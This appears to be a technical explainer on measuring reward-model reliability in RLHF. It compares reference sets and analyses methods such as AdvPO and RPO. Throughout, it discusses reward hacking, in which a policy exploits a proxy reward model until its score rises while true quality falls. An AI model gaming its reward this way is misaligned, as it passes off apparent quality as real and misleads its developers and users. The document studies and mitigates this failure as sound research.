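# Labelled preference data or reference-policy samples: what to measure reward-model reliability against

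## Why a reward model needs a reference set, and what the candidates are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train a language model on judgements that nobody can write down as a rule, such as which of two summaries is better. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score highly on the reward model. The reward model stands in for the annotators during training, when the language model writes far more text than anyone could read.

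A reward model scores any text, including text quite unlike anything the annotators compared, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether the text was familiar. Deciding whether to trust a score therefore requires a reference set, which is a collection of responses that counts as familiar, and a way to measure how far a new response lies from it. Researchers have built reference sets from the labelled pairs, from the language model's own outputs before reinforcement learning, and from a probability model fitted to the labelled responses. These are roughly interchangeable under one condition, which real training pipelines often fail to meet.

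### From comparisons to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used the pipeline to train models that summarize Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). The pipeline has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a pretrained language model learns to imitate good examples, here summaries that the posters wrote themselves. The result is the SFT model. In reward modelling, people choose between two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from their choices. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with an extra linear layer that outputs a single number. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and it also starts as a copy of the SFT model. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, here proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the policy more likely to write responses that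 score well.

Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model that Stiennon and colleagues describe as ten times larger.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a reward function $r$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

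$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

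Only the difference between the two scores appears in the formula, so adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions also lead to the same optimal policy under the penalized training described below. The ambiguity is therefore harmless for reinforcement learning, but it means that a score of 7 has no meaning on its own, and that no threshold on raw scores can separate the responses a reward model judges well from those it judges badly.

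Developers set the zero point of a reward model's scores by convention, and conventions differ. Stiennon and colleagues shift the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset average zero, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shift them so that the initial policy's outputs average zero.

The third stage rarely maximizes the score alone. The usual objective is

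$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

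Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already given the second reason, describing the penalty as keeping the policy near "the range where r is valid".

The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from its starting distribution, but that justification concerns the distribution the reward model was trained on. The formula has no term for the labelled data, so the argument holds only if the two distributions are the same.

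### What goes wrong without one

When a policy trains against a reward model for long enough, its score keeps rising while its true quality levels off and then falls. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking. Measuring it directly would take a fresh batch of human labels at every point in training, which is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses sampled from the policy, with a tenth of them held out for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

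The gold score rose, peaked and then fell as optimisation against the proxy increased. For best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve $d(a - b\,d)$. Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. The curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, after which further optimisation lowers the gold score. For reinforcement learning they fitted $d(a - b \log d)$, with its own constants.

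A gold model is a convenient stand-in for the truth, but it can't reproduce the disagreements and mistakes of real annotators. The rise and fall also appears without one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used tasks with checkable answers. With best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then dropped to 71.5% at 512 samples. On the harder BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

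Random noise in the proxy score doesn't by itself explain why quality falls. If the proxy score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high scores would partly select for noise, but more optimization would never hurt. The true gain would be a fixed fraction of the apparent gain, equal to the variance of the true reward divided by the total variance. With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement would be real. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall needs some other cause, and they mainly suspect that the reward model fails outside its training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better among the labelled pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

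A reference set is worth having because noise is only part of the problem with reward models. If it were the whole problem, knowing how far a response lies from the training data would be of little use.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model that best fits human choices on the SFT model's outputs will generally not be the best fit on a later policy's outputs, unless it can represent human judgement perfectly. The two best fits typically coincide only at the first training step. Even unlimited labels on the SFT model's outputs don't close this gap.

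Test accuracy also gives little warning of reward hacking, because held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), which covers training for clinical counselling and creative writing, the original reward model scored 78.48% on its test set and a retrained one scored 78.61%. Reward hacking appeared with both.

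How much optimization can a given set of labels support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a bound in a simplified model where each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $s$. The average gain over the starting policy is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may spend, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt.

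Inside the minimum, $K$ measures how far the policy has moved from its start, and the term with $M$ comes from the labelled data. The $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses. As far as anyone can tell, a response that nobody compared has average reward, so choosing it gains nothing on average, however small the KL divergence. The assumption of independent rewards is severe, because real reward models generalize from one response to similar ones, and only $p$ allows for that.

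Still, experiments support the $\sqrt{\log M}$ shape. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the best achievable gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so I wouldn't rely on the square root. The returns are slow under either fit. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%. All of these comparisons came from the reference policy itself, so the experiments don't show what happens when they come from elsewhere.

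### The candidates

The most direct reference set is the preference dataset, including both chosen and rejected responses, because the reward model learned its scores from these examples. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvPO, which measures distance to this set.

Another option is a sample of the SFT model's outputs. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use this set for their method, InfoRM, in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Such a sample is practical because anyone with the model can draw as many outputs as they like, without annotators or access to the reward model's training data.

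Yu and colleagues make a similar choice. They penalize responses that look unusual compared with samples from the policy, which they describe as an "efficient empirical proxy for the training distribution of the reward model". That can't be literally true in their main experiments, because the policy is a Llama 3.2 model from 2024 and the reward model, OASST, is from 2023. The penalty still raised accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples from 71.5% to 81.1%.

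This probably doesn't show by itself that policy samples are a good guide to where a reward model is reliable. Selecting on the penalty alone, without the reward score, gave 80.3% on GSM8K, and on BigBench-Hard it gave 22.1%, against 11.0% for the penalty and reward score combined. On problems with one right answer, a response typical of the policy may simply be more likely to be correct, whether or not the reward model is reliable.

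The remaining candidate is a behaviour policy, a next-token distribution that describes how the responses in a dataset were generated. BSPO, introduced by Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, uses one to keep the policy within the support of the labelled data. The distribution comes from fitting a language model to the reward model's training data. It adds no independent evidence about what annotators saw, so the three candidates rest on only two bodies of data. Where labelled responses are sparse, the fitted distribution also extrapolates from its pretraining. BSPO checks whether each token has non-negligible probability under this distribution instead of computing a distance.

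In the textbook pipeline, as Rafailov and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues describe it, the labelled pairs are samples from the SFT model. If that is so, and the prompts match, the preference dataset is a finite sample of the SFT model's outputs, so reference sets built from either will closely resemble each other. A KL penalty towards the SFT model then also keeps the policy near the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both set up their experiments this way.

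In practice, training pairs have come from mixed sources from the beginning. Stiennon and colleagues sent annotators summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the original posters and various baselines. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) breaks down the training pairs by origin. The largest group, with 18,065 pairs, compares a human-written summary with one from a supervised model. In another 16,273 pairs, both summaries came from the same supervised model, and in 12,688 pairs both came from policies already trained with PPO. A reward model that uses this mixture is trained on many summaries that the final SFT model would seldom write. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports a less varied mixture, mostly from supervised policies with some from PPO policies.

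The gap can be wider when developers reuse a public preference dataset, because its responses may come from models they don't have. When the original SFT model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch by training a reference policy on the dataset's preferred responses. That policy was therefore a model of the preferred half of the labelled data.

### Two sets, opposite verdicts

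Comparing responses with a reference set requires a measure of distance. Methods of this kind usually work with embeddings, the vectors a model uses internally to represent a prompt and response. A simple measure is the angle between a response's embedding and the average embedding of the reference set. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) applies it to UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using policies trained on preference pairs with different strengths of pull towards a reference policy. Each increase in the pull brought the responses closer to the labelled data but made an ensemble of reward models disagree more about them, although disagreement should fall as responses get closer to the data.

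Perhaps distance to the labelled data is just a poor guide to reliability. Or perhaps this distance is too crude, since an average carries no information about how widely the set spreads around it. Mahalanobis distance deals with the second worry and leaves the first standing. For an embedding $z$ and a reference set with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z - \mu)}.$$

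The covariance matrix records how much the set varies in each direction, and its inverse makes a deviation count for less in directions where the set varies more. When the features are uncorrelated, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by its feature's variance.

In an invented example, two uncorrelated features have mean zero in both the labelled responses and the SFT outputs. The first tracks length and the second tracks how technical the wording is. The labelled responses have variances 1 and 4, so annotators saw answers of similar length that varied widely in how technical they were. The SFT outputs have variances 4 and 0.25, so they vary widely in length but little in how technical they are. The two responses of interest are a very long one, $u = (4, 0)$, and a technical one, $v = (0, 2)$.

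| Response | Distance from the labelled set | Distance from the SFT set |
|---|---|---|
| $u = (4, 0)$ | $\sqrt{16/1} = 4$ | $\sqrt{16/4} = 2$ |
| $v = (0, 2)$ | $\sqrt{4/4} = 1$ | $\sqrt{4/0.25} = 4$ |

If a reference set follows a normal distribution, its squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. With two features, 1% of the set's members have a Mahalanobis distance above about 3.03. With that cutoff, $u$ is rejected against the labelled set but accepted against the SFT set, and the reverse is true of $v$.

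The two errors have different consequences. Suppose the reward model learned from the narrow range of lengths in its labelled data that longer is better. Then $u$ is the sort of response that reinforcement learning will find, and a check against SFT outputs accepts it. The same check rejects $v$, even though annotators compared many responses like it, and the policy loses any improvement it might have made in that direction. Moving the cutoff doesn't help, because $u$ is more unusual than $v$ relative to the labelled data but less unusual relative to the SFT outputs.

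## AdvPO: distance to the labelled preference data

AdvPO (adversarial policy optimization) uses the labelled pairs as its reference set. Zhang and colleagues combined a score for how uncertain the reward model is about a response, given the responses annotators compared, with a training objective that uses the same mathematics to constrain the policy. Either part can work without the other, and the experiments support them to different degrees.

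### The uncertainty score

A reward model's score can be written as $r(x,y) = \phi^{\top} e(x,y)$, where $e(x,y)$ is the embedding from the encoder (the body of the network) and $\phi$ holds the weights of the head (the final linear layer). Zhang and colleagues expect the encoder and the head to generalize differently, because the encoder learns broad representations from pretraining on huge amounts of text, while the head depends entirely on the preference dataset. They cite earlier experiments in which retraining only the last layer of a network on a small clean dataset made the network much more robust to misleading correlations. If the head is the weak part, the score's reliability depends mainly on how well the labelled data determine the head's weights in each direction of embedding space.

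They summarize the labelled data in one matrix:

$$M_D = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ e_i^{+} (e_i^{+})^{\top} + e_i^{-} (e_i^{-})^{\top} \Big].$$

Here $e_i^{+}$ and $e_i^{-}$ are the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected response in pair $i$, the sum runs over all $N$ pairs, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant that keeps the matrix invertible. Each labelled response makes $M_D$ larger in the direction of its own embedding. The uncertainty of a new response with embedding $e$ is

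$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e^{\top} M_D^{-1}\, e},$$

where $b$ sets the overall scale.

With two features and $\lambda = 1$, for example, $M_D = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ if the squared first features of the labelled responses add up to 99 and their second features are all zero. A new response with embedding $(1,0)$ then scores $b\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1b$, and one with embedding $(0,1)$ scores $b$. A response at $(1,1)$ scores about $1.005b$, so the labelled data on the first feature doesn't offset the lack of data on the second. One more labelled response at $(0,1)$ would change the matrix to $\mathrm{diag}(100, 2)$ and lower the second score to about $0.71b$.

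The formula resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but $M_D$ is a sum over the labelled data, whereas a covariance matrix is an average. If annotators compared twice as many responses of the same kinds, uncertainty would fall by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$, but the Mahalanobis distance would stay the same. The formula also measures distance from the origin instead of from the average labelled response. The score is therefore closer to a margin of error on the reward than to a measure of how typical a response is. It also takes little compute and memory. After inverting the matrix once, a developer needs about $d^2$ operations per response for an embedding with $d$ features, and only one reward model in memory.

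Theorem 3.1 of the paper connects the score to the reward model's error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|r^*(x,y) - \hat r(x,y)| \;\le\; U(x,y) + \text{const},$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $r^*$ is the true reward that generated the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, and the scale $b$ inside $U$ grows as $\delta$ shrinks. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network with a positive definite neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In an infinitely wide network it stays fixed during training, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Positive definiteness means, roughly, that no training input is redundant given the others. Real reward models have finite width and their features change during training, so the theorem is a motivation for the score and doesn't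 guarantee its accuracy for any actual model.

In the proof, the true reward is $\phi^{*\top} e(x,y)$, for some ideal head $\phi^*$, plus a bounded remainder from the encoder. The next step is to argue that the learned head $\hat\phi$ is probably close to $\phi^*$, with $(\hat\phi - \phi^*)^{\top} M_D (\hat\phi - \phi^*) \le b^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this bound on the head's error gives a bound on the reward's error.

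Zhang and colleagues drop the constant when they compare responses because it is the same for all of them. But the constant is only a bound on the encoder's error, which could be small for one response and large for another. The score would not reflect that difference.

The step about the head also seems to overstate how much the labels constrain its weights. The labels depend only on score differences, so a comparison constrains the weights only along the difference between the two embeddings, but $M_D$ adds up the chosen and rejected embeddings separately. If the two responses in every pair in the example above had the same first feature, the annotators' choices would contain no information about the first weight. A response at $(1,0)$ would still score $0.1b$, whereas a matrix built from differences would give it $b$. This could happen if a dataset's designers matched the responses in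 each pair for length to keep annotators from favouring long answers. The labelled set would contain many long responses, but the reward model would have learned nothing from the labels about whether longer is better.

### Training against the worst plausible head

Once there is a region of plausible heads, a cautious developer can train the policy against the least favourable head in it. AdvPO's objective is

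$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\phi \in C}\; \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\phi^{\top} e(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{\top} e(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big\} - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})\big],$$

where $C$ contains every head with $(\phi - \hat\phi)^{\top} M_D (\phi - \hat\phi) \le b^2$, and $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference response to the same prompt. The minimum has a closed form. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the reference responses. The worst head and the resulting reward are

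$$\phi_{\min} = \hat\phi - \frac{b}{\sqrt{g^{\top} M_D^{-1} g}}\, M_D^{-1} g, \qquad \phi_{\min}^{\top} g = \hat\phi^{\top} g - b\sqrt{g^{\top} M_D^{-1} g}.$$

So the policy earns its estimated lead over the reference responses, minus the uncertainty of that lead.

With $M_D = \mathrm{diag}(100,1)$, $b = 1$, a learned head $\hat\phi = (1,1)$ and a difference $g = (1,1)$, the estimated lead is 2 and the penalty is about 1.005. The worst head is about $(0.990,\ 0.005)$. It keeps almost all the learned weight on the first feature, which the labelled data cover well, and removes almost all the weight on the second. The policy can therefore still gain reward from the first feature but almost none from the second.

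Earlier methods subtracted a penalty from each response's reward according to its uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic, because the length of an average vector is never more than the average length of the vectors. If half of the policy's responses differ from the references by $(0,1)$ and half by $(0,-1)$, penalizing each response separately subtracts $b$ from every reward, while AdvPO's penalty is zero because the differences average to zero. This makes sense for judging the policy as a whole, since an error in the second weight would inflate half of the rewards and deflate the other half by the same amount.

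Because of this averaging, AdvPO restrains the policy's average drift but doesn't screen individual responses. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that using a single worst case for all responses corrects their rewards along one shared direction. They prove this for a simpler region that ignores $M_D$, and conclude that responses with reliable and unreliable rewards get the same penalty. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the size of the correction depends on how far each embedding extends along the shared direction. The correction can even raise a reward. If the policy has drifted by $g = (0,1)$ in the example, a response at $(0,1)$ loses $b$ and a response at $(0,-1)$ gains $b$, although both have an uncertainty score of $b$.

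The reference responses keep the method from being too cautious. The penalty pulls the policy's average embedding towards that of the reference responses. Without them, $g$ would be just the policy's average embedding, and the penalty would pull the policy towards the origin of embedding space, which has no particular meaning. The reference responses can be any acceptable answers, such as good answers from annotators or outputs of the SFT model. Zhang and colleagues require them to have a positive true reward on average, which is an awkward condition because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero.

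AdvPO therefore uses the labelled pairs to determine how uncertain each direction is, the reference responses as a baseline, and the KL penalty to keep the policy near the SFT model. A developer could replace any one of these without changing the other two.

### Does the score rise when the reward model fails?

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on two datasets. Anthropic HH has about 170,000 dialogues in which people chose the more helpful or harmless of two assistant responses, and TL;DR is the Reddit summarization data. They used gold models with 13 billion parameters to relabel half of each preference dataset, then mislabelled 30% of the pairs at random. They trained proxy reward models with 7 billion parameters on these labels, reaching a validation accuracy of 69% on Anthropic HH and 76% on TL;DR. They then trained a policy of the same size against each proxy for 1,500 steps of PPO,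 with no KL penalty, to provoke as much overoptimization as possible. Every ten steps, they recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and the uncertainty of the policy's responses.

Uncertainty rose along with the gap between proxy and gold reward. The correlation was 0.984 on Anthropic HH and 0.994 on TL;DR. The paper also measured how well disagreement within ensembles of three reward models tracked the gap. For an ensemble of 7-billion-parameter models, which takes far more compute to train and run, the correlations were 0.980 and 0.909. For an ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models, closer to AdvPO in total size, they were 0.787 on Anthropic HH and −0.594 on TL;DR, where its members tended to agree more as the gap widened. Using five small models instead of three didn't fix this.

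Correlations this high probably describe averages over many responses at each step, so they are weak evidence that the score can identify a single bad response. Any quantity that rises steadily during training, such as KL divergence from the SFT model, would also correlate strongly with a steadily rising gap. The experiment doesn't compare the score with any such quantity, though Anthropic HH would be a good dataset for doing so because its labelled responses differ from the SFT model's outputs. The labelled responses come from an unnamed language model, while the SFT model was trained on conversations shared by ChatGPT users.

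The choice of estimator affects the uncertainty estimate even when the reference set is fixed. Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, which predicts a reward and a variance from similarity to known examples, and built it from 2,000 randomly chosen training points. It behaved much like their own score on Anthropic HH, but on TL;DR its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when proxy and gold reward still agreed.

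In the same setting, AdvPO kept the gold reward high while plain PPO's gold reward fell. The KL penalty was switched off, so the uncertainty region and the reference responses must have prevented a similar fall. The reference responses in this experiment were the chosen responses in the dataset.

### How much the reference responses contribute

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the original human labels, restored the KL penalty, and compared the final policies' responses. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped. If the results conflicted or GPT-4 returned a tie, three people voted. The table shows the percentages of AdvPO wins, ties and losses on 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR.

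| AdvPO's opponent | Anthropic HH: win / tie / loss | TL;DR: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75.0 / 7.0 / 18.0 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55.0 / 6.0 / 39.0 |
| Same uncertainty score, penalty on each response | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67.0 / 3.0 / 30.0 |
| Ensemble of three 3B reward models | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77.0 / 3.0 / 20.0 |
| Ensemble of three 7B reward models | 29.3 / 48.8 / 21.9 | 60.0 / 7.0 / 33.0 |
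| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74.0 / 9.0 / 17.0 |

AdvPO won more often than it lost against every opponent. The last row compares it with a version without reference responses. On Anthropic HH, removing them made little difference, since chance could easily produce a gap of 73 wins to 61 losses. Removing them mattered much more on TL;DR, where AdvPO beat the version without them by 57 percentage points, the same margin by which it beat plain PPO. When PPO also had reference responses, AdvPO's margin over it was 16 points.

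These comparisons are indirect, and two policies that lose to a third by the same margin may not be equally good. Still, much of AdvPO's gain on TL;DR seems to have come from the reference responses rather than the uncertainty region. It's odd that the reference responses helped PPO at all, because with a fixed head the reference term doesn't depend on the policy, so subtracting it leaves the best policy unchanged. Perhaps having a separate baseline for each prompt made training less noisy.

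The score seems useful even without reference responses. A version that simply subtracts it from each response's reward won 50% of comparisons with plain PPO on TL;DR, lost 30% and tied 20%. This version lost to full AdvPO by 37 points, while AdvPO without references lost by 57, so the less pessimistic objective may not have helped there. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the quality of the reference responses, which is good in TL;DR and varies in Anthropic HH. The choice of baseline therefore matters in practice, and the theory of pessimistic training gives separate reasons to prefer some baselines to others.

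Ono and colleagues ran an independent test with smaller models. They measured how often a gold model preferred each policy's response over a reference answer from the dataset, human-written or otherwise. "Plain RL" is Dr.GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. SignCert-PO is their own method.

| Task and policy | SFT model | Plain RL | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
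|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

AdvPO helped the weakest model a great deal. On TL;DR, it harmed Qwen2.5 1.5B and made no difference to Qwen2.5 3B. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it mostly prevented the damage that plain RL did, without clearly improving on the SFT model. It beat BSPO in five of the six settings. Each training step took about 45% to 53% longer than plain RL. Some figures, including AdvPO's for the two larger models on TL;DR, come from a single run.

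SignCert-PO did better than AdvPO in all six settings without using the labelled data. Its reference set is, in effect, the group of responses the policy has just written for the same prompt. For each response, it computes the smallest change to the reward model's head that would move the response's reward to the other side of the group's average. The size of that change equals the gap between the response's reward and the group average, divided by the distance between the response's embedding and the group's average embedding. Responses that flip easily get little or negative weight in training.

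This is some evidence that a developer doesn't need the labelled pairs, which often aren't available for a reward model that someone else trained. But Ono and colleagues generated all their labelled pairs by sampling from the SFT model, so the policy's initial outputs came from the same distribution as the reward model's training data. Knowing the labelled data should help more when the pairs come from another source, but nobody has run this comparison with such pairs.

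### What the score misses

$M_D$ is computed from embeddings and doesn't use the labels, so with the encoder held fixed, reversing every label in the dataset would leave it unchanged. Suppose annotators regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The reward model learns this preference from many examples, and the uncertainty is low because the responses are familiar. Collecting more labels from the same annotators lowers the uncertainty further without correcting the error. Theorem 3.1 doesn't address this problem, because it defines the true reward as whatever generated the labels, so a consistent annotator mistake counts as part of the true reward.

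Ensembles have a similar weakness, since their members can all learn the same mistake. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue that a pessimistic reward is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate behind it. They add that standard training labels make the reward model's confidence less accurate, because a response that annotators would prefer 51% of the time and one they would prefer 99% of the time are both recorded as the winner.

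Accurate uncertainty matters more because there is no agreement on how to turn it into a penalty. AdvPO subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty by assuming an adversary who can distort the reward distribution but is penalized for doing so. If the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the cautious reward is $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, where for simplicity they use the KL coefficient $\beta$ to set the adversary's penalty as well. If one response is ten times as uncertain as another, AdvPO's rule, applied to each response, penalizes it ten times as heavily, while Hahami and colleagues' rule penalizes it a hundred times as heavily. Zhang and colleagues chose $b^2$ from the values 1, 5, 10 and 15 by watching uncertainty and reward during training, so the region of plausible heads is tuned and does not have the stated probability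 of containing the ideal head.

Errors in the embedding are harder to deal with. If the encoder gives nearly the same embedding to an accurate summary and to one that swaps two people's names, both get nearly the same reward and uncertainty, however large $M_D$ is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they use only the last layer and suggest trying intermediate ones. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes an earlier finding that ensembles varying only the last layer brought limited gains in best-of-n sampling, while LoRA ensembles, which also make small adjustments inside the network, did about as well as full ensembles. This suggests that part of the useful uncertainty lies in the encoder. But AdvPO beat a LoRA ensemble by 65.5% to 19.0% on Anthropic HH, so a better account of the encoder's uncertainty doesn't guarantee a better policy.

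The broadest comparison of such estimators is *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich. It covers ensembles of small heads on a frozen encoder, LoRA ensembles, a method that randomly switches off parts of the last layer, and a Bayesian linear head that closely resembles AdvPO's score. The Bayesian head also computes $\sqrt{e^{\top} H^{-1} e}$, but builds its matrix from differences within pairs:

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(e_i^{+} - e_i^{-}\big)\big(e_i^{+} - e_i^{-}\big)^{\top}.$$

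This avoids the problem with features that both responses share. The full Bayesian formula would also give more weight to pairs where the model's predicted preference is closer to 50/50, so a pair with equal scores would count about five and a half times as much as a pair whose scores differ by three points. *RewardUQ* leaves these weights out to save computation, as AdvPO does.

The researchers trained each estimator on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known answers. Their main measure gives better scores for confident correct predictions and worse scores for confident wrong ones. The Bayesian head scored best in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads did better when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods with a frozen encoder did well when the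 encoder came from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, but did worse than the others when it came from a general-purpose language model.

This result supports the worry about embeddings, but it doesn't apply directly to AdvPO. Zhang and colleagues trained the whole reward model on the preference data before computing $M_D$, so their encoder had some chance to adapt to the task. *RewardUQ* also includes no reinforcement learning and evaluates only fixed test pairs, while AdvPO needs uncertainty estimates that remain reliable on responses from a policy optimized for high reward scores.

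Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty doesn't show whether an unfamiliar response is good or bad. Pessimism penalises both, so the policy forgoes some real improvements. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses uncertainty to decide which model judges each case. The fast reward model handles cases with low uncertainty, and a stronger but slower language model handles the rest.

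## RPO: preferred responses in the data as the baseline

AdvPO uses reference responses as a baseline alongside the uncertainty region. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) make the baseline central to their method, regularized preference optimization (RPO). RPO also starts from a pessimistic reward, but the pessimism becomes an ordinary supervised loss on baseline responses. In their experiments, these are the preferred responses in the preference dataset.

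The labelled pairs therefore serve two purposes. Preferred and rejected responses are equally important for showing where reward is known, and the preferred responses also provide a baseline for the policy to improve on. A dataset may serve one purpose well but not the other. For example, thousands of comparisons between poor answers would provide a lot of information about the rewards of poor answers, but the preferred responses would be a weak baseline.

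### Why a cautious estimate needs a baseline

Suppose a developer wants the policy with the highest worst-case reward across all reward functions that fit the labels. The labels constrain only the differences between scores, so a reward function still fits them if all its scores are lowered by the same amount. Because that amount has no limit, every policy's worst-case reward is minus infinity, and the developer can't rank the policies.

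Subtracting the average reward of a baseline policy fixes this, because any such drop cancels out. The result is a cautious estimate of how much the policy's average reward exceeds the baseline's, and comparisons do contain information about such differences. The choice of baseline also affects which policy scores best. The adversary chooses a reward function that makes the policy look bad relative to the baseline, but it can't make a policy close to the baseline look much worse.

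### From the max-min objective to two losses

Liu and colleagues' objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\Big\{\mathcal{L}_D(r) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big\}.$$

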